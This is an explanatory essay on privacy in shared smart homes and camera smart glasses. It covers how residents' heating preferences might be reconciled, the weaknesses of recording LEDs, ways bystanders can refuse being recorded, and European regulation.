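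This is an automation surprise that somebody causes on purpose. A person whose heating turns off every night may suspect the thermostat, or themselves, before they suspect their partner. Interference is harder to detect when the agent learns, because a change in its behavior often does come from something it has learned.

One defence is to show who or what caused each change. The app in the Seattle study sent such notices, but the platform it ran on couldn't distinguish an automation from a person at the switch, so the app showed only "Triggered by an automation or manually". That ambiguity can help an abuser hide what they did. A better notice, on the heater itself, might read "Off at 2:00, from Sam's phone".

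But the same record can help the abuser, because a log of lights and doors shows when a partner came home. An agent could therefore show the causes of recent changes to whoever is in the room, while withholding other people's movements from an account holder who is elsewhere. The heater's own button should also override remote commands for several hours. These measures would make secret harassment harder, but Zeng and Roesner didn't try to defend against a determined abuser, and it would be wrong to present them as protection from one.

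Sensors can't detect whether someone agreed out of fear. If a person presses "Approve" because their partner is standing over them, the answer is clear and well authenticated, but it isn't consent. In a home shared by two adults, an agent should therefore not treat an approval as permanent, and should let either adult withdraw it without asking the other.

### Two residents and one heater

Most disagreements at home are milder. Suppose Mia, who set up the bedside agent, wants the bedroom at 21°C overnight, and Jonas sleeps best at 17°C. Four simple rules give these results:

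| Rule | Both in bed | Only Jonas at home |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | 21°C | 21°C |
| The person present decides | No answer | 17°C |
| The strictest limit wins | 17°C, if less heating counts as stricter | 17°C |
| Compromise setting | 19°C | 19°C |

If the owner decides, the result is predictable, but Jonas has to sleep in a room that is too warm even when Mia is in another city. The "owner" is also usually whoever created the account, and creating an account is a poor reason to let someone decide for everyone who shares a bedroom.

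Letting the person present decide solves that problem, but it fails when both are in bed. It would also put a guest who is alone in the house in charge of the heating. And it depends on detecting people reliably, but the Nest sometimes missed people who were sitting still.

The strictest-limit rule works well for a camera, because anyone who objects can have it turned off and the others usually lose little. With a heater, the rule gives Jonas the temperature he wants every night. It is fairer if both residents set limits instead of naming their favourite temperature. If Mia can't sleep below 18°C and Jonas can't sleep above 20°C, the agent can choose any temperature in between. But if Mia's minimum is 20°C and Jonas's maximum is 18°C, no temperature satisfies both.

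A compromise looks best when discomfort grows quickly with distance from the ideal. Suppose Mia wants 21°C, Jonas wants 17°C, and each person's discomfort is the square of how many degrees the room is from what they want. At 21°C, Mia's discomfort is 0 and Jonas's is 16. At 19°C, each has a discomfort of 4, so the total falls from 16 to 8. However, splitting the difference rewards exaggeration. If Mia asks for 25°C, the midpoint rises to 21°C, the temperature she actually wants.

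The residents can remove that incentive by agreeing on a default in advance, such as 19°C. The agent then takes the middle value of Mia's request, Jonas's request and the default. If Mia asks for 21°C and Jonas for 17°C, the agent chooses 19°C, and it would do the same if Mia asked for 25°C. If they ask for 21°C and 22°C, the agent chooses 21°C, so the default doesn't override them when both want a warm room. They need to agree on the default only once, and can do so when both are awake.

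The agent can sensibly follow the heater preference of whoever is home alone and use the middle value when both people are home. Suppose the room is at 21°C and Jonas mutters "Turn off the heater" while Mia is asleep. His instruction is clear, but Mia hasn't agreed to a cold room. The agent should lower the target to 19°C and show the new setting on the clock.

If the agent always obeyed the latest command, Mia might wake up and turn the heater back up, and the two could reverse each other all night without discussing it. After the first reversal, the agent could instead hold the agreed temperature until morning and show both requests at breakfast.

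Compromise doesn't work for a door lock, because a door is either locked or unlocked. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) mentions partners who disagree about giving a third party the code to a smart lock. A strict rule that both partners have to approve a new code, and that either can cancel it, makes more sense here. The rule needs an exception for carers, so that one partner can't keep out the other's carer.

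### Recording lights

Strangers can't agree on rules with a device's owner beforehand, as people who live together can. Their main protection from camera glasses is a small recording light, and more of them now depend on it. Collins (2026) reports in *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* that Meta's manufacturing partner sold more than 7 million pairs of Meta's glasses in 2025.

A white LED on the frame of the glasses lights up when the wearer takes a photo or video. The light only helps bystanders who are facing the glasses, see it and know what it means. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) describes a study by HateAid, a German organisation that opposes digital violence. In the study, 61% of adults did not recognise the LED as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

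HateAid is campaigning for a sales ban, so it has an interest in such results. But they are consistent with an American survey reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), in which only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise camera glasses. Neither result shows how many people notice the light in a real street. A two-week diary study that Gao and colleagues review doesn't show this either, because it collected wearers' accounts instead of measuring what bystanders saw.

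Hamburg's data protection authority examined two generations of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2026 and concluded that the recording light is hard to see in many surroundings, especially outdoors in sunshine (Nicolaus, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*). It found that only people who are close by and looking almost straight at the glasses can regularly see the light. Nicolaus notes that the authority doesn't say which distances and angles it tested.

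The authority's other finding matters more for AI agents. When the wearer asked the built-in AI about something in view, the light glowed only weakly on the first-generation model and not at all on the second. Even a bystander who knows what the light means could therefore wrongly think the camera is off.

German officials disagree about the recording LED on smart glasses. Germany bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret recording. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the ban, thinks it can't prohibit the glasses because the LED makes recording recognisable.

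Some wearers also hide the light. Meta announced in July 2026 that its glasses would stop recording if someone covered the LED, and TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* confirmed that the update works. *歐盟發布智慧眼鏡隱私指引 防堵錄影功能侵害民眾權益* (何, 2026) reported that Amazon's Indian site was still selling stickers to block the light in October, including some advertised for secretly recording business meetings.

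A physical shutter would avoid part of the problem, because people can see that a closed shutter blocks the camera's view. A dark LED may mean that the camera is off, or that the light is broken or covered. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes an earlier study whose participants strongly preferred shutters to LEDs.

### Other ways to warn, refuse or hide

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wants stronger warnings. Its chair suggested bright lights, sounds and notifications on nearby phones when the EDPB published its statement on smart glasses in October 2026. Researchers have also designed ways for bystanders to refuse. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, review many of them:

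| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | A click or spoken cue announces the recording | It disturbs a quiet room and gets lost in a noisy one |
| Phone notification | The glasses alert nearby phones over Bluetooth | It misses people without a phone and could flood a busy station with alerts |
| Gesture or badge | The camera stops when it detects a sign of refusal | The bystander has to know about the camera first |
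| Wireless preference | A bystander's phone broadcasts "don't record me" | Glasses from other manufacturers can ignore it |
| Infrared lights | The bystander wears lights that blind the camera | The bystander has to carry them everywhere |
| Automatic blurring | Software obscures people who aren't part of the interaction | Bystanders can't tell that it has worked |

The software can also misread a gesture, as it can a nod, and the camera then keeps recording someone who has refused. Blurring requires the software to work out who is a bystander. One system, BystandAR, uses the wearer's gaze and the direction of sounds to distinguish a conversation partner from the people behind them. Bystanders don't have to do anything, which makes the system attractive in a crowd, but the camera still has to capture them before the software can hide them.

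Wang and colleagues surveyed 525 people in China about smart glasses. Of these, 232 were current or potential wearers and 293 were bystanders whom the glasses might affect. Bystanders wanted more prior consent and more control over the sharing of recordings than wearers were willing to accept. In sensitive places, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. The survey asked about imagined scenes, and people may be more timid in front of a real stranger.

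The researchers then asked 20 people to evaluate 12 protective methods in paired interviews. Every method involved a trade-off. A warning strong enough to notice disrupts the conversation, and a right to refuse burdens the people who must use it. Automatic protection takes decisions away from users, and systems that hold people accountable require them to identify themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend simple visible signals in public spaces, some form of negotiation in semi-public ones, and automatic protection in the most sensitive places.

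Glasses can also record less to begin with. Gao and colleagues describe a design in which speech triggers recording. In one study, 150 people judged videos of the design and preferred it to continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear.

### Can notice stand in for consent?

Someone wearing camera glasses may pass 500 people while walking through a station. The wearer can't ask each of them for consent, so the dispute is about whether a warning is enough.

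One argument for notice is that a consent rule would forbid ordinary uses of cameras. A parent couldn't film a child's first bicycle ride in a park if a jogger in the background hadn't agreed, and a blind person couldn't ask their glasses whether the crossing is clear. *Die Zukunft des Sehens* (Schmidt, 2026) describes how such glasses make it easier for some people to take part in daily life. People in public already accept that others may see and photograph them, and a visible signal lets those who mind turn away or object. *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that governments should use existing laws against misuse and pass general privacy legislation instead of restricting a particular technology. Governments could then punish someone who films in a changing room while letting everyone else keep using the glasses.

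One objection to warnings is that they help only people who notice them and can act on them. In *Anquatschen, abfilmen, ausnutzen*, Eller (2026) describes how a man approached a young woman, Zeina, while she was sunbathing in Hamburg. She found out that he had filmed her when someone sent her the video. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that to opt out, people must know about the recording, walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete it. A woman who has just fended off a stranger may not want to approach him to ask.

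A bystander's silence is weak evidence that they don't mind being recorded. In a German poll by the industry association Bitkom, *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026), 76% of people didn't want others to record them with smart glasses. For a rough estimate, suppose that the other 24% don't mind, that half of all bystanders can see the recording light, and that 39% of those recognise it, as in HateAid's study. About 20% of bystanders then know about the recording. Even if 90% of those who know and mind speak up, silence raises the probability that a bystander doesn't mind only from 24% to 28%.

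People also can't tell from a white warning light what will happen to the pictures. In 2024, two Harvard students used Meta's glasses, a face-search engine and public databases to find strangers' names, workplaces and home addresses, according to Collins. *Meta Faces UK And US Investigations Over AI Smart Glasses Privacy Concerns* describes an official inquiry and a class-action lawsuit that followed reports of contractors reviewing intimate footage from the glasses.

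The EDPB's non-binding *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) divides responsibility between wearers and companies. A wearer who shares a video only with family or friends generally falls outside EU data-protection law, though other laws may apply. Manufacturers and AI providers that decide how to use the data have their own duties and shouldn't rely on wearers to inform bystanders. According to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, the EDPB considers consent from bystanders difficult to obtain. It also considers the usual alternative, a company's "legitimate interest", particularly hard to demonstrate for AI training. Soares reports that EU governments are backing changes that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training.

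Both sides are right about different uses. If the glasses analyse one picture to answer a question about a crossing and then delete it, the people in it lose very little, and a reliable signal such as a light is a reasonable substitute for asking them. That isn't enough if someone keeps the picture to identify a stranger, publish it or train an AI model, because those uses can harm people long after it was taken. A wearer can usually ask one recognisable person before publishing a video of them, but a company that can't ask 500 commuters still isn't entitled to train a model on their faces.

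Whoever runs a place can also decide for everyone in it. New York has banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts (Constantin, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, 2026), and the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly banned them in 2026, even for people with prescription lenses (Ars Technica, *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes*, 2026). Such a ban protects people who would never notice a recording LED, but it also takes away the help blind visitors get from their glasses. An exception for disability aids, with recording switched off, would reduce that harm. At home the host can decide, and in Bitkom's poll 62% said they wouldn't let in someone wearing smart glasses.

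Regulators and courts may soon go further. In November 2026, the Dutch privacy regulator tested six models of AI camera glasses and recommended that people hold off buying any for everyday use. A week later, Dutch campaigners and a consumer organisation asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, require changes to those already sold, and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by December 24.
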